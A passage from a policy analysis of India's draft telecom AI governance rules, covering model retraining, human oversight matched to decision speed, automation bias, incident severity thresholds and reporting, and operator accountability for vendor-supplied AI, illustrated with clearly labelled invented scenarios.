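The draft would require new assessments before a modification, but many models change constantly. An operator might retrain its fraud filter every night on the latest calls. If each retraining counted as a modification, this one filter would need 1,095 assessments a year, and staff would soon copy the previous day's forms instead of reassessing the filter. Exempting all retraining would let the operator replace almost everything the filter had learned without telling the designated officer.

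Under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and assessed them at the start. TRAI could adopt a similar rule. The officer would approve a retraining plan with limits, and each new version would go into use only if it passed automatic tests. A new data source, a new purpose or a new power, such as suspending numbers instead of just showing warnings, would need fresh assessments. So would a lower threshold for flagging calls, even if the model stayed the same.

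The tests should compare each version with the one the officer approved. Suppose the filter's wrongful flag rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.02 percentage points a night. Each version would look fine compared with the previous night's, but after 100 nights the rate would be 3 per cent.

A run of successful changes can also make people careless about the next one. In July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and internet services across the country for about a day, affecting more than 12 million customers. The consultancy Xona Partners, which reviewed the outage for Canada's regulator, found that Rogers had initially rated a seven-phase network upgrade as high-risk. After the early phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm downgraded the later work to low-risk. The sixth phase therefore received less scrutiny, and it brought down the network. An Indian operator's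 risk classes could fail the same way if a good record alone could lower them.

None of this would catch drift like that caused by the new metro station, which only monitoring can reveal.

### Matching human oversight to the speed of the decision

TRAI wants human oversight of every AI system, including low-risk ones. Free Press Journal describes the duty as "appropriate human supervision", while Kumar reports that employees would have to monitor the systems and intervene when a system makes an incorrect decision. The word "appropriate" leaves operators a lot of discretion.

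A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or review its decisions afterwards. Approving each action gives the most control but takes the most time. Reviewing decisions afterwards takes the least time but can only limit or repair harm that has already begun.

Some decisions in a mobile network are made far too fast for a person to approve, since a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a light. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for radio networks, divides control loops into those that take less than 10 milliseconds, those that take between 10 milliseconds and one second, and slower ones.

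| Decision | Time available | Workable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Which phone in a cell sends data next | Under 10 milliseconds | Fixed limits, with a review of the results |
| Steering a phone to a less busy cell | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Fixed limits, with staff who watch overall results and can switch the function off |
| Shifting a stadium crowd's traffic | Minutes | Monitoring with power to cancel, and approval of unusually large shifts |
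| Suspending a customer's number | Usually hours | Approval of each suspension |
| Installing a new model across a region | Days or weeks | Approval at each stage of the installation |

Even when a person has minutes to decide, there can be too many decisions to approve individually. If software produces 2,000 traffic plans every five minutes and an engineer needs 30 seconds to check each one, the operator would need 200 engineers working without a break. They would probably start approving plans without checking them long before the end of the shift.

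Suspensions are different because employees could check each one. If a filter proposed 300 a day and each took ten minutes to check, about seven employees would spend a total of 50 hours a day on the work. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can employ that many people. When a fraud seems to be under way, the filter could block outgoing calls for an hour while someone reviews the case.

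For the fastest loops, engineers make the important human decisions in advance, when they set the limits and decide what will switch the function off. Calling an employee who watches a screen of averages the overseer of each decision would be misleading. TRAI could ask operators to state which form of oversight applies to each system and why the person overseeing it has enough time to act.

### How often people catch automated errors

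The best evidence on human oversight comes from medicine and aviation, and it is discouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received correct advice in every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three.

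The doctors who received correct advice scored about 85 per cent, and those who received some wrong advice scored about 73 per cent. The effect on the three flawed cases alone was probably larger. The trial shows that trained professionals who were free to reject bad advice often failed to do so. It doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without a chatbot, since both groups had one.

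Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

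An older experiment is closer to the work of a network control room. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that pointed out problems. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent of responses followed it, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

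None of these studies measured telecom staff, so their exact percentages should not be applied to telecom networks. Network engineers may do better than students, and checking a traffic plan is different from reading a breast scan. But the conditions that make people miss errors are all present in a telecom network: the system is usually right, errors are rare, and the person has other work to do.

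An operator could cheaply test how well its staff catch the AI's mistakes. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A telecom operator could similarly show its engineers 50 faulty traffic plans a month, using software to stop those plans from reaching the network. If the engineers caught 30, the operator would know they had missed two in five. Without such a test, it could not tell whether a month with no interventions meant that the AI had made no mistakes or that nobody was paying attention.

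### Customers flagged by mistake

Individual cases in which automated tools wrongly flagged or disconnected Indian subscribers are poorly documented. The public figures mostly count the phone numbers that a tool flagged, warned or cut off, and include little information on how many of those decisions were wrong.

DoT's checks for SIM cards taken out on false documents provide the closest thing to large-scale evidence. One of its tools, ASTR, uses facial recognition to find the same face in photographs that subscribers gave under different names. In August 2023 the government said an analysis of 1.14 billion connections had found more than 6.6 million suspicious ones. More than 5.2 million lost service after failing a new identity check.

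That leaves up to 1.4 million suspicious connections that had not been cut off. Some of these subscribers had presumably proved who they were, while others may still have been waiting for a check, so not all of them were necessarily flagged by mistake. The 5.2 million may not all have been fraudulent either, because someone who missed the message, or was away from home and couldn't produce documents in time, would also have failed the check. But the check gave honest subscribers a chance to keep their numbers, which is the main argument for having one before disconnecting anyone an automated system has flagged.

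TRAI's own anti-spam plans could make such a step more important. In March 2026 it proposed that callers could lose their connections because of operators' AI flags, even if no subscriber had complained, according to PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts*. The operator would disconnect all of a violator's connections, so a clinic with 12 numbers could lose all of them because its reminder calls on one looked like spam.

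In response, the operators' association referred TRAI to an alternative framework for using the companies' AI spam detection, which it had sent on 27 March (COAI, 2026). So the operators did not oppose using AI against spam, and the dispute was partly about what should happen after the AI flags suspected spam.

TRAI's October draft calls for appropriate human supervision of automated decisions, but its March proposal included severe penalties that could begin with an automated flag. The two are compatible only if a person examines the evidence before disconnection and the customer can respond to it. Lahoti's September warning about wrongly labelling legitimate customers also supports these safeguards.

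### More autonomy, with a way back

Operators have good reasons to want networks that run with less human help. Baburajan points to lower operating costs and a better experience for customers. Automation can also be faster. If a traffic plan has to wait ten minutes for approval, the crowd at the stadium may lose service before it takes effect. Engineers also make mistakes, and some brought down Rogers' network by changing a router's settings. If software makes fewer errors than the staff it replaces, a rule that slows it down could leave customers worse off.

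Lahoti accepts much of this, and told operators in September that AI is leading towards much more autonomous networks. But at TRAI's January event he said that human oversight is indispensable because automated decisions may affect millions of users, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI reshaping telecom operations, raises transparency and accountability concerns*.

The two positions are largely compatible, because an operator can let software act alone most of the time if people can stop it quickly and the network still works afterwards. The September speech included a call for both an override and a fallback, but the reported duty to intervene covers only the override. Neither EconoTimes nor Kumar mentions a requirement that service continue when the AI is switched off, and the final guidelines should include one.

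Both need more engineering than they might seem to. If an engineer cancels the shift of traffic from cell A to cell B, the software will measure the same crowd five minutes later and probably order the same shift again. A useful override has to last until someone lifts it, and it has to work during a failure. Rogers' engineers struggled to reach their own equipment because their management network depended on the network that had gone down.

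Where the software runs also affects the fallback. Speakers at the February summit asked which AI functions should stay at the "edge", in or near the base stations, and which should run in distant data centres, according to Digital Watch. A function at the edge can respond faster and keep working if the link to the data centre breaks, but the operator then has thousands of copies to update and, if something goes wrong, to switch off.

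An untested fallback may not work, and engineers who haven't managed a busy cell by hand for three years may have forgotten how. On an ordinary evening each month, the operator could switch off the traffic software in a few cells and have staff run them on fixed settings. Some calls might drop during the exercise, but far fewer than if staff first tried this during a cricket final.

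## The October 2026 draft: reporting AI incidents

When an AI system fails, the operator would, under TRAI's draft, record the incident, investigate it and rate its severity as critical, high, moderate or low. It would report only critical and high incidents to TRAI, in a form and within a time that TRAI prescribes.

TRAI has not yet defined the criteria for the scheme's four levels or set the reporting deadlines, according to Free Press Journal. An operator with an outage could not tell from the draft whether or by when it had to report it. The press accounts also do not define an AI incident, so it is unclear whether operators would have to record near misses.

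### What an operator would have to record

EconoTimes reports that the duty to record and investigate covers all AI incidents. Taken literally, this would be impossible for operators to follow, because their spam filters could wrongly flag millions of calls a day. A sensible rule would treat mistakes with the same cause as one incident. For example, an operator whose filter wrongly flagged clinics would open a single record and note how many were affected.

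The investigation depends on good logs. To find out why a traffic model failed, engineers need to know what measurements it received, what it forecast, which settings it changed and whether anyone intervened. A fraud filter that retrains every night is especially hard to investigate, because the version that made the mistake may be gone by morning. The operator should save a copy of the system before repairing anything. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a company investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

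India already has an official standard for such records, written by DoT's Telecommunication Engineering Centre. The government adopted it under the Telecommunications Act in a notice published on 24 April (The Gazette of India, 2026), but the notice does not require anyone to report incidents. The standard probably resembles the schema, or list of fields for each record, that Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* while Agarwal worked at the Centre.

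Agarwal and Nene's schema has 30 fields. Four hold details about the person who submits the report and stay hidden from other users. The rest cover the incident, the AI application, the severity, the cause and eight kinds of harm, from physical injury to violations of human rights. They compared their list with the two main public databases of AI incidents and found that neither had a field for severity, cause or software version.

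The version number is particularly useful because if a traffic program fails at one operator, another operator running the same version knows to check its own copy.

But the schema has no separate fields for how long an incident lasted, how many people it affected or what the operator did to fix it. The operator could put this information in the written summary of up to 250 words, but a regulator can't easily add up figures scattered through text. TRAI should include all three fields in its prescribed form, because duration and the number of people affected are the most obvious basis for a severity level.

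### Choosing a severity level

TRAI's four levels have the same names as those in Agarwal and Nene's schema, so their examples are a reasonable guide to what TRAI may mean by each level. The table's third column adds invented thresholds in customer-hours, the number of customers who lose service multiplied by the hours they are without it.

| Severity level | Agarwal and Nene's examples | Customer-hours lost (invented) | Report to TRAI? |
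|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Major nationwide outages, complete system failures | More than 5 million | Yes |
| High | Significant disruptions, major service degradation | 100,000 to 5 million | Yes |
| Moderate | Regional outages, partial service degradation | 1,000 to 100,000 | No |
| Low | Minor interruptions, brief slowdowns | Under 1,000 | No |

The examples are too vague to use as criteria. The draft classifies a regional outage as moderate and a significant disruption as high, but most regional outages are significant disruptions. Under this scheme, an operator that lost service across a whole state could call the incident moderate and not report it.

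Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument. An outage that cuts off 50,000 people for four hours amounts to 200,000 customer-hours, so it would be rated high. The US telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, has long used a similar measure, with a usual threshold of 900,000 user-minutes (15,000 user-hours) for outages of at least half an hour.

Customer-hours can also capture slow failures. In the village with slow internet, suppose 2,000 people had poor service for three hours every evening for two years, or about 4.4 million customer-hours. Even if an hour of slow internet counts as only a tenth of an hour without service, that is about 438,000 customer-hours, and the incident would be rated high. But if the operator counted one month at a time, it would get 18,000 and rate the incident moderate. TRAI would have to specify both how much to discount slow service and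 the period over which operators count.

Customer-hours are a poor measure when the harm falls on a few people. If a fraud filter wrongly suspends one person's number for ten days, the loss is only 240 customer-hours, but that person may have been unable to reach a bank or a doctor. Wrongful suspensions need their own threshold, such as 100 people suspended in a month or anyone suspended for more than a week. A death or a widespread failure of emergency calls should count as critical regardless of the number of customer-hours lost.

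Operators would presumably rate their own incidents and have an incentive to rate them moderate rather than high. Numerical criteria would also help with this, because TRAI could check a rating against the operator's traffic records.

### The EU's rule for serious incidents

The EU's AI Act has no severity levels. It requires a report when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

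- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

AI CERTs lists reporting deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The company can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

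The rule was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission. But in July the EU adopted fixed delays for its duties on high-risk AI (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main duties for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The incident rule covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to produce many reports from telecom networks before then.

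TRAI could usefully copy the EU's list of consequences and its staged deadlines, but not its threshold for infrastructure, which would exclude almost every telecom outage. The EU requires the company that supplies the AI system to report incidents, while TRAI would require the operator to do so. TRAI's choice is better for early warning because the operator is the first to notice that calls are failing.

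### A three-hour outage in one city

Suppose an operator has 800,000 customers in a city, and its traffic software records missing measurements as zero, the fault described earlier. At 6 pm an update stops a third of the city's base stations from reporting how busy they are. The software treats these stations as empty and moves traffic to them until they are overloaded. Phones that lose their connection keep trying to reconnect, which adds to the load, and the failure spreads across the city.

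An alarm sounds at 6.20. Engineers cancel the changes, but five minutes later the software makes them again. At 8.40 they switch the software off, and by 9 pm everyone has service again.

If all 800,000 customers lost service for the three hours, the outage amounted to 2.4 million customer-hours, which makes it high under the invented thresholds. Under Agarwal and Nene's examples, it could be moderate, as a regional outage, or high, as a significant disruption, and that rating would determine whether TRAI heard about it.

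The software's risk class doesn't determine the incident's severity, because high-risk software could cause a low-severity incident and a low-risk chatbot could cause a high-severity one.

The table shows whom the operator would have to tell.

| Recipient | Report required? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own incident records | Yes, under the draft | None reported |
| TRAI, as an AI incident | Only if the severity is high or critical | Not yet set |
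| TRAI, as a network outage | No, because it lasted less than four hours | Does not apply |
| DoT | Perhaps, if there was a risk to telecom cyber security | Six hours, with details within 24 |
| CERT-In | Doubtful, unless there are signs of an attack | Six hours |
| Data Protection Board | No, because no personal data leaked | Does not apply |

The six-hour deadlines, counted from the alarm, expire at 12.20 am. By then the engineers may know that the software overloaded the cells but not why the base stations stopped reporting, which an attacker could have caused. A cautious operator would therefore notify DoT, CERT-In and TRAI around midnight. The next day, after finding the faulty update, it would write to all three again, for a total of six messages about an incident that involved no attack.

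If the outage had lasted four and a half hours and covered the whole district, the operator would have had to send TRAI two reports on the same event, one about the outage and one about the AI.

TRAI also has to decide whether its own deadline begins when the operator notices the outage, learns that AI was the cause, or rates the incident as high. Starting with the rating would be a mistake, because an operator could gain time by rating slowly. Requiring a short notice within a day of noticing the outage, and a full report after the investigation, would be better. An operator not yet sure that AI was involved could say so in the notice.

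The first rating may also be wrong. If the operator learned a week later that someone had died because an emergency call failed, it would have to change the rating to critical. The final guidelines should require operators to report such changes, including those from moderate to high.

### Who would keep the two databases

The draft calls for two central databases, one of AI incidents and one of AI-related harm to telecom users. The second would also show how each case was resolved. Press accounts do not make it entirely clear who would run them. EconoTimes does not name anyone, while Free Press Journal reports that operators would need the databases.

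Most likely, each operator would keep its own pair, and "central" means one database for the whole company instead of one for each department or region. EconoTimes also lists record-keeping among operators' duties. But its wording could equally describe a database shared across the sector, and TRAI should clarify this in the final text.

If each operator keeps its own database, other operators might never learn from its moderate incidents. Suppose engineers at one operator notice the missing-measurement fault after it has disrupted a single neighbourhood for ten minutes. They record it and fix it, but have no duty to tell TRAI. Another operator with the same software would learn of the fault only when its own network failed. With a shared database, it could fix the software first.

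Other parts of the government have been planning shared incident databases. Grover's *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (June 2025) described a draft of the Engineering Centre's standard that would ask companies to report network outages, security breaches and AI mismanagement so that the government could build a database. NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reported that the Principal Scientific Adviser proposed a national database in January 2026, as MeitY's committee had done earlier.

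These plans need not conflict with TRAI's. Operators could keep detailed records themselves and send a shorter version to a shared database, as long as everyone used the same fields. The need for common fields is the best reason for TRAI to adopt the official standard, with the missing fields added, instead of creating another form. Adopting the standard could eventually help international vendors too, since the International Telecommunication Union has been drafting a similar schema for AI incidents in cable networks.

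### How a complaint would become a record of harm

The user-harm database would depend on the ordinary complaints system. Under TRAI's 2012 rules, customers complain to their operator first and can then appeal to an authority within the same company. In May 2026, TRAI's *Draft Telecom Consumers Complaint Redressal (Fourth Amendment) Regulation, 2026* proposed amending these rules so that operators would accept complaints around the clock through websites, apps and chatbots and send customers regular updates. TRAI took comments until 12 June and issued the final amendment on 2 November, three days after it published the AI draft.

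Customers often can't tell that AI has harmed them. A clinic may complain that patients have stopped answering its reminder calls, but not know that a filter has labelled its number as spam. If the complaints staff treat this as a network fault, the harm never enters the database. An operator could avoid this by automatically checking whether any of its AI systems had flagged or restricted a complaining customer's number.

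The clinic's own operator would receive the complaint, but it may also be unable to remove the label or explain it, because the call recipient's operator runs the spam detection. If each operator keeps its own database, TRAI will need a rule for passing such complaints to the operator whose filter made the mistake, with a deadline for that operator. A shared database would make this easier.

Complaints can also reveal incidents that engineers have missed. One complaint about a mislabelled clinic is a grievance, but 40 in a week suggest a bad update to the filter. Staff should then open an incident record and link the complaints to it. Otherwise the operator might remove 40 labels one at a time and leave the faulty filter running.

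The complaints system will still miss some people harmed by AI. People in the village with slow internet may assume that it is slow in every village and see no reason to complain.

### The case for compulsory reports

The main argument for reporting AI incidents is that it can help operators avoid repeating one another's failures. The EU has similar aims, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists as early warning, accountability, prompt correction and transparency.

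Europe's experience with telecom outages supports compulsory reporting. Operators there must report significant incidents whatever the cause, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the totals. Of the 168 incidents it counted for 2021, about three in five were system failures and fewer than one in ten were malicious. Rules that covered only attacks, as India's mostly do, would have missed most of these incidents. Compulsory reporting can therefore reveal ordinary faults, though these figures cover all outages and don't show how often AI fails.

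Voluntary databases have collected much less. By September 2024 the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, had 759 incidents from all sectors and countries, according to Agarwal and Nene. Another public collection, AIAAIC, had 1,009, but some of its entries were not about AI failures, including one about smog from gas turbines that powered a data centre. A company also has little reason to publish its own mistakes if it can stay silent and still read about its competitors'. A reporting duty that applies to all operators removes this advantage.

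Aviation shows that people will report problems voluntarily when doing so gives them some protection. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent more than two million confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports within ten days. But airlines must still report accidents. India could similarly require reports of serious AI incidents and offer a confidential channel for near misses.

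### The case against them

**Duplication** is the easiest objection to answer. In the city outage, the operator's engineers might spend the evening filling in three forms while trying to restore service. TRAI, DoT and CERT-In could agree to accept the same first notice, with the time, place, number of customers affected and suspected cause. Each could ask for more details later, so none of them would lose information.

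Over-reporting is a bigger problem for operators' internal records than for TRAI. The draft requires operators to report only critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI, which should keep the number manageable if the thresholds are sensible. But it also requires them to investigate every incident, so engineers could spend as much time on trivial errors as on dangerous ones. TRAI could let operators investigate low-severity incidents in groups, perhaps once a month, and look for common causes.

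Confidentiality is harder to protect. A report may reveal how a company runs its network, or describe a weakness that other operators have not yet fixed and that an attacker could use. Removing the company's name, as Agarwal and Nene recommended, won't do much to hide its identity because there are so few large operators. Anyone who read about a three-hour outage in a particular city could look up which operator had failed that evening. TRAI could publish the cause and the remedy after a delay, and leave out the city.

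**Fear of liability** may do the most damage, because it affects what operators write even when they do report. A company that expects customers to sue, or TRAI to punish it, has reason to describe a model's failure as an ordinary equipment fault. The Engineering Centre's 2025 draft emphasised learning from incidents over penalising those who report them, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. Press accounts of TRAI's draft mention neither this emphasis nor the good-faith protection that Agarwal and Nene proposed.

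Complete immunity would go too far, since an operator could skip its tests, cut off service to a city and escape any penalty by reporting the incident. TRAI could instead promise not to punish an operator for what it discloses in a prompt and honest report. It could still punish failures it established from other evidence.

Hiding an incident would also have to cost more than reporting it. Suppose a report costs an operator ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees) in staff time, compensation and lost customers, and TRAI discovers one in ten hidden incidents. An operator that considered only money would then report only if being caught cost it more than ₹5 crore, ten times as much. TRAI could lower this figure by finding more of the hidden incidents, for example by comparing operators' reports with their traffic records and customer complaints.

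## The October 2026 draft: responsibility for AI bought from vendors

Other companies build much of the AI that operators would have to test, oversee and report on. TRAI's draft would hold operators accountable for the outcomes of AI they build themselves and of AI "procured/ outsourced from a third party or a combination thereof", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). For example, an operator would answer for a traffic model its own engineers wrote, one it bought, or one it bought and then retrained on its own data.

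### What "accountable" could mean

The word "accountable" could refer to any of several claims. If a vendor's fraud filter wrongly cuts off a clinic's phone for a week, TRAI may want an explanation and a correction, the clinic may want compensation for lost appointments, and the operator may want the vendor to reimburse it for the cost of the mistake.

The draft settles only who answers to TRAI, which is the operator. It could not send TRAI to the vendor for an explanation.

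The draft does not seem to settle whether the clinic gets any money. Press accounts mention no right to payment, amounts or claims procedure, although Hindustan Times describes operators as "directly answerable" for anything that goes wrong, which sounds like a promise of compensation. The proposed database of harm to users would show how each complaint ended, but a complaint can end without payment, for example with a restored number and an apology.

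Customers can also take operators to consumer courts, as India's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 in a dispute over a Vodafone bill. TRAI's service-quality rules also give customers a rebate or extra validity when an outage across a district lasts more than 24 hours, regardless of who wrote the faulty software. The clinic would get nothing under the outage rule because only its own number stopped working. TRAI's new rule might help it a little in a consumer court, since the operator would struggle to argue that it wasn't responsible for the vendor's model.

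The press accounts also mention no rule for dividing losses between operator and vendor, so the split would depend on their contract. The vendor could pay all of the loss or none of it, and the operator would be accountable to TRAI either way. SEBI's rule for financial firms likewise specifies who is responsible for an AI tool.

A British outage shows how the three claims can differ. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for about 32 million people on O2's network for most of a day. The software was not AI, but the companies were in the same positions as an operator and its AI vendor. Customers blamed O2, which credited its monthly subscribers with two days' charges, and British newspapers reported that O2 wanted up to £100 million from Ericsson.

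### The companies behind an operator's AI

Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and BSNL all work with several equipment suppliers, software developers, cloud providers and AI companies, according to Baburajan. These vendors differ in what they can see and change.

Network equipment makers are the hardest vendors to replace. In 2024 Vodafone Idea agreed to buy equipment worth $3.6 billion from Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung over three years. The manufacturer usually keeps updating the software, including any AI in it, for years. EconoTimes reports that Nokia, with the chipmaker NVIDIA, has introduced a platform on which operators can build their own AI agents to run parts of the network. Such an agent would be a "combination" under TRAI's rule, because the operator would write the instructions and the vendors would supply nearly everything else.

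Cloud companies rent out the computers that run the software. In August 2025 Reliance Industries, Jio's parent company, announced that Google Cloud would set up computing facilities for it at Jamnagar in Gujarat. A cloud company may know nothing about a fraud model it hosts, but the model stops working if the cloud service goes down.

In 2025 Airtel gave its customers a year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service, and Jio offered many of its customers 18 months of Google's Gemini. Under TRAI's draft, Airtel probably would not be responsible for a wrong answer from Perplexity, because Perplexity is a separate product bundled with a phone plan. But if Airtel used the same technology in a chatbot that takes complaints, the chatbot would be part of its telecom service and Airtel would be responsible for it.

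Integrators combine equipment and software from different suppliers into one network. Tata Consultancy Services, for example, led the group that built BSNL's 4G network, with radio equipment from Tejas Networks and core software from C-DOT, the government's telecom research centre. When such a network fails, the integrator may be the only company that understands how the parts affect one another.

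The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that different companies often do different parts of the work on a single AI system, from defining the problem and collecting data to training, testing and deployment. It wants each company to be accountable for the risks it handles, whereas TRAI would hold one company accountable for all the risks.

This can leave the operator responsible for the actions of companies it has no contract with. A small internet provider might buy a complaints chatbot from an integrator, which rents a model from a developer, which runs it on another company's cloud. If the developer changes the model, the provider can complain only to the integrator, which may not have known about the change.

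### A remote update that blocks honest customers

Here is how the rule might work in practice, with invented figures. An operator sends calling-pattern data to a fraud model that a vendor runs in the cloud. The model gives each phone number a score from 0 to 100. The operator blocks outgoing calls from any number that scores above 90 until an employee reviews the case. On a normal day, the filter blocks 300 numbers and seven employees review them all.

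At 2 am on a Tuesday, the vendor installs a new version without telling the operator. It is better than the old one at ranking fraudsters above honest customers, but it gives higher scores. Many honest customers who used to score 80 now score 92. The filter starts blocking 3,000 numbers a day. By the end of Thursday, it has blocked 9,000, the staff have reviewed 900, and 8,100 customers are still waiting.

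The vendor improved the model, and the operator's limit of 90 worked until someone changed the scores. Under TRAI's rule, the operator is still responsible for the 8,100 blocked customers.

**Before the update**, the operator needed to know that a new version was coming. The draft calls for assessments before a modification, but it is unclear from press accounts whether this includes changes the vendor makes remotely. It should, because operators could otherwise avoid the assessments by leaving every change to their vendors. But if it does, an operator that got no warning of an update would break the rule without knowing it.

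With notice, the operator could easily have tested the new version without looking inside the model. It could have run it on last week's customers, blocking no one, and counted how many scored above 90. It would have found ten times the usual number and raised its limit before the designated officer approved the update.

The operator could also have protected its customers without any notice. If the filter had switched from blocking to warnings once it had blocked more than 600 numbers in a day, the damage would have stopped early on Tuesday.

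During the failure, the most useful entry in the logs would be the model's version number. An engineer who saw blocks jump just as the version changed would suspect the update within minutes. Without the version number, the jump would look like a wave of fraud, and the engineer would naturally keep blocking.

Afterwards, the operator would record the incident and the customers' complaints. It would probably also have to tell TRAI, since thousands of wrongful blocks in three days should count as high severity. Other operators may use the same model, and the vendor could hear about the fault from three of them before any of them knew the others were affected. Press accounts of the draft mention no duty for vendors to report anything.

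The investigation could also run into a legal problem. The vendor's engineers would want to see honest customers' records to find out why those customers scored so high. Reliance Jio told TRAI in 2022 that its licence did not let it share personal data with third parties for AI without consent. An operator under similar terms might have to invite the engineers to work on its computers, or prepare test records that don't identify anyone.

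### What the contract has to provide

The operator can do much of this only if the vendor has agreed to help. The table lists four contract terms and what each would have changed.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Two weeks' warning, a trial copy, and a right for the operator to delay or reverse the update | The operator finds the higher scores before any customer does |
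| Access to logs | Records of versions, settings and scores, delivered within a day of a request | The operator finds the cause on Tuesday |
| Audit rights | Access to test results and release procedures for the operator or an independent expert | The operator learns in advance that the vendor does not check for shifts in scores |
| Indemnity | Repayment of losses that the vendor's changes cause | The operator recovers some of the cost |

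The two-week notice period needs an exception for urgent security fixes, because waiting that long to repair a known weakness could be more dangerous than installing an untested update. The vendor could install such a fix at once, and the operator could test it the same day.

TeckNexus' *India Telecom AI Governance*, a consultancy's guide, suggests that operators also ask vendors for evaluation results, lists of AI components and data for audits. A component list would be most useful when the chain of suppliers is long, because the small internet provider would at least learn whose model its chatbot uses.

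If the model is "open", meaning that its developer publishes it for others to use, the operator may be able to inspect and test it freely. But A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* warns that developers of "open" models release very different amounts of material, and that the licence may restrict how companies use the model or contain terms on liability. Someone who downloads a free model also usually has no one to ask for an indemnity.

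Even an indemnity from a paid vendor may cover little of an operator's loss. Suppose the three days of wrongful blocks cost the operator ₹4 crore in refunds, extra staff and lost customers, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or ₹1 crore. The operator would bear the other ₹3 crore.

A customer's losses can far exceed what the vendor's contract requires it to pay. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions of dollars. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia let its main claims go ahead, so the limit may not hold. But few operators would want to rely on winning such a lawsuit.

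### Why one company should answer

The blocked customers know only their operator and can't find out which of four companies changed a score. Neither they nor TRAI should have to wait while those companies blame one another. If a single party is answerable, it has to restore the numbers before arguing over who pays.

The operator is also the right party to hold responsible. It picked the vendor, set the limit at 90 and decided that a high score should stop someone from making calls, when it could have had the filter show warnings instead. It can switch the filter off, which customers cannot do. It also keeps the savings from using AI, so it is fair for it to take the risks. Jagran reports that the draft makes companies answerable for both.

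If the rule covered only AI that operators had built themselves, they could avoid responsibility for a dangerous system by buying it from a vendor. Trowers & Hamlins, a British law firm, calls this "moral outsourcing" and doubts that courts, regulators or the public would accept it as a defence.

The rule should also put some pressure on vendors, because an operator that pays for its vendors' mistakes will ask for better notice and larger indemnities. India has only four large mobile operators, so a vendor would lose a large part of the market if one of them left.

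### Where the rule asks too much

The main objection is that an operator can be responsible for AI it cannot examine. Vendors rarely let customers see how a commercial model works, partly to protect their intellectual property. ITFA (2025), a trade-finance association, found the same problem among financial institutions, where the gap between what vendors and their customers know is growing. If large banks have trouble understanding the AI they buy, telecom operators probably will too.

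This objection is only partly right. The higher fraud scores were easy to detect from outside, as are many other faults, such as biased results or traffic plans that overload a cell. But some faults appear only in conditions that nobody thought to test. Ericsson's certificate worked until it expired, and probably no ordinary test by O2 would have revealed the problem beforehand. An attacker could also train a model to behave normally except when it receives a particular signal, and an operator that did not know the signal could test the model for months without finding the fault.

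For faults like these, it is still reasonable to make the operator explain what happened and help its customers. Punishing it as though it had been careless would be unfair and would not make the next fault easier to find. TRAI could consider whether the operator asked for notice, tested the updates and limited what the system could do. The national guidelines support this approach, since they base accountability on each company's function, the risk and the care it took. TRAI's rule, at least as the press describes it, mentions only outcomes, which makes it stricter than the principle it is supposed to apply.

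Bargaining power is a more serious problem for small companies. Jio can refuse to sign a contract that lets a vendor change a model without notice. An internet provider with 5,000 customers must accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the product, which may not be possible if the AI is part of the router. The provider would then carry the same responsibility as Jio but have no way to pass any of it on to the vendor.

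TRAI could help by publishing a short set of standard contract terms. Vendors would not have to accept them, but a small provider would have a better case if every other operator in India asked for the same terms. Small providers could also negotiate together through an industry association and share the cost of one expert to test a product they all use.

The rule also does little about a fault that reaches several operators through one vendor. Each operator would answer for its own customers, but none would be responsible for their shared reliance on the same model. Ericsson's expired certificate disrupted O2's network and SoftBank's network in Japan on the same day. To see this risk in advance, TRAI would need to know which operators share a vendor, which is another reason to ask operators for inventories of their AI systems.

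### How the EU divides the duties

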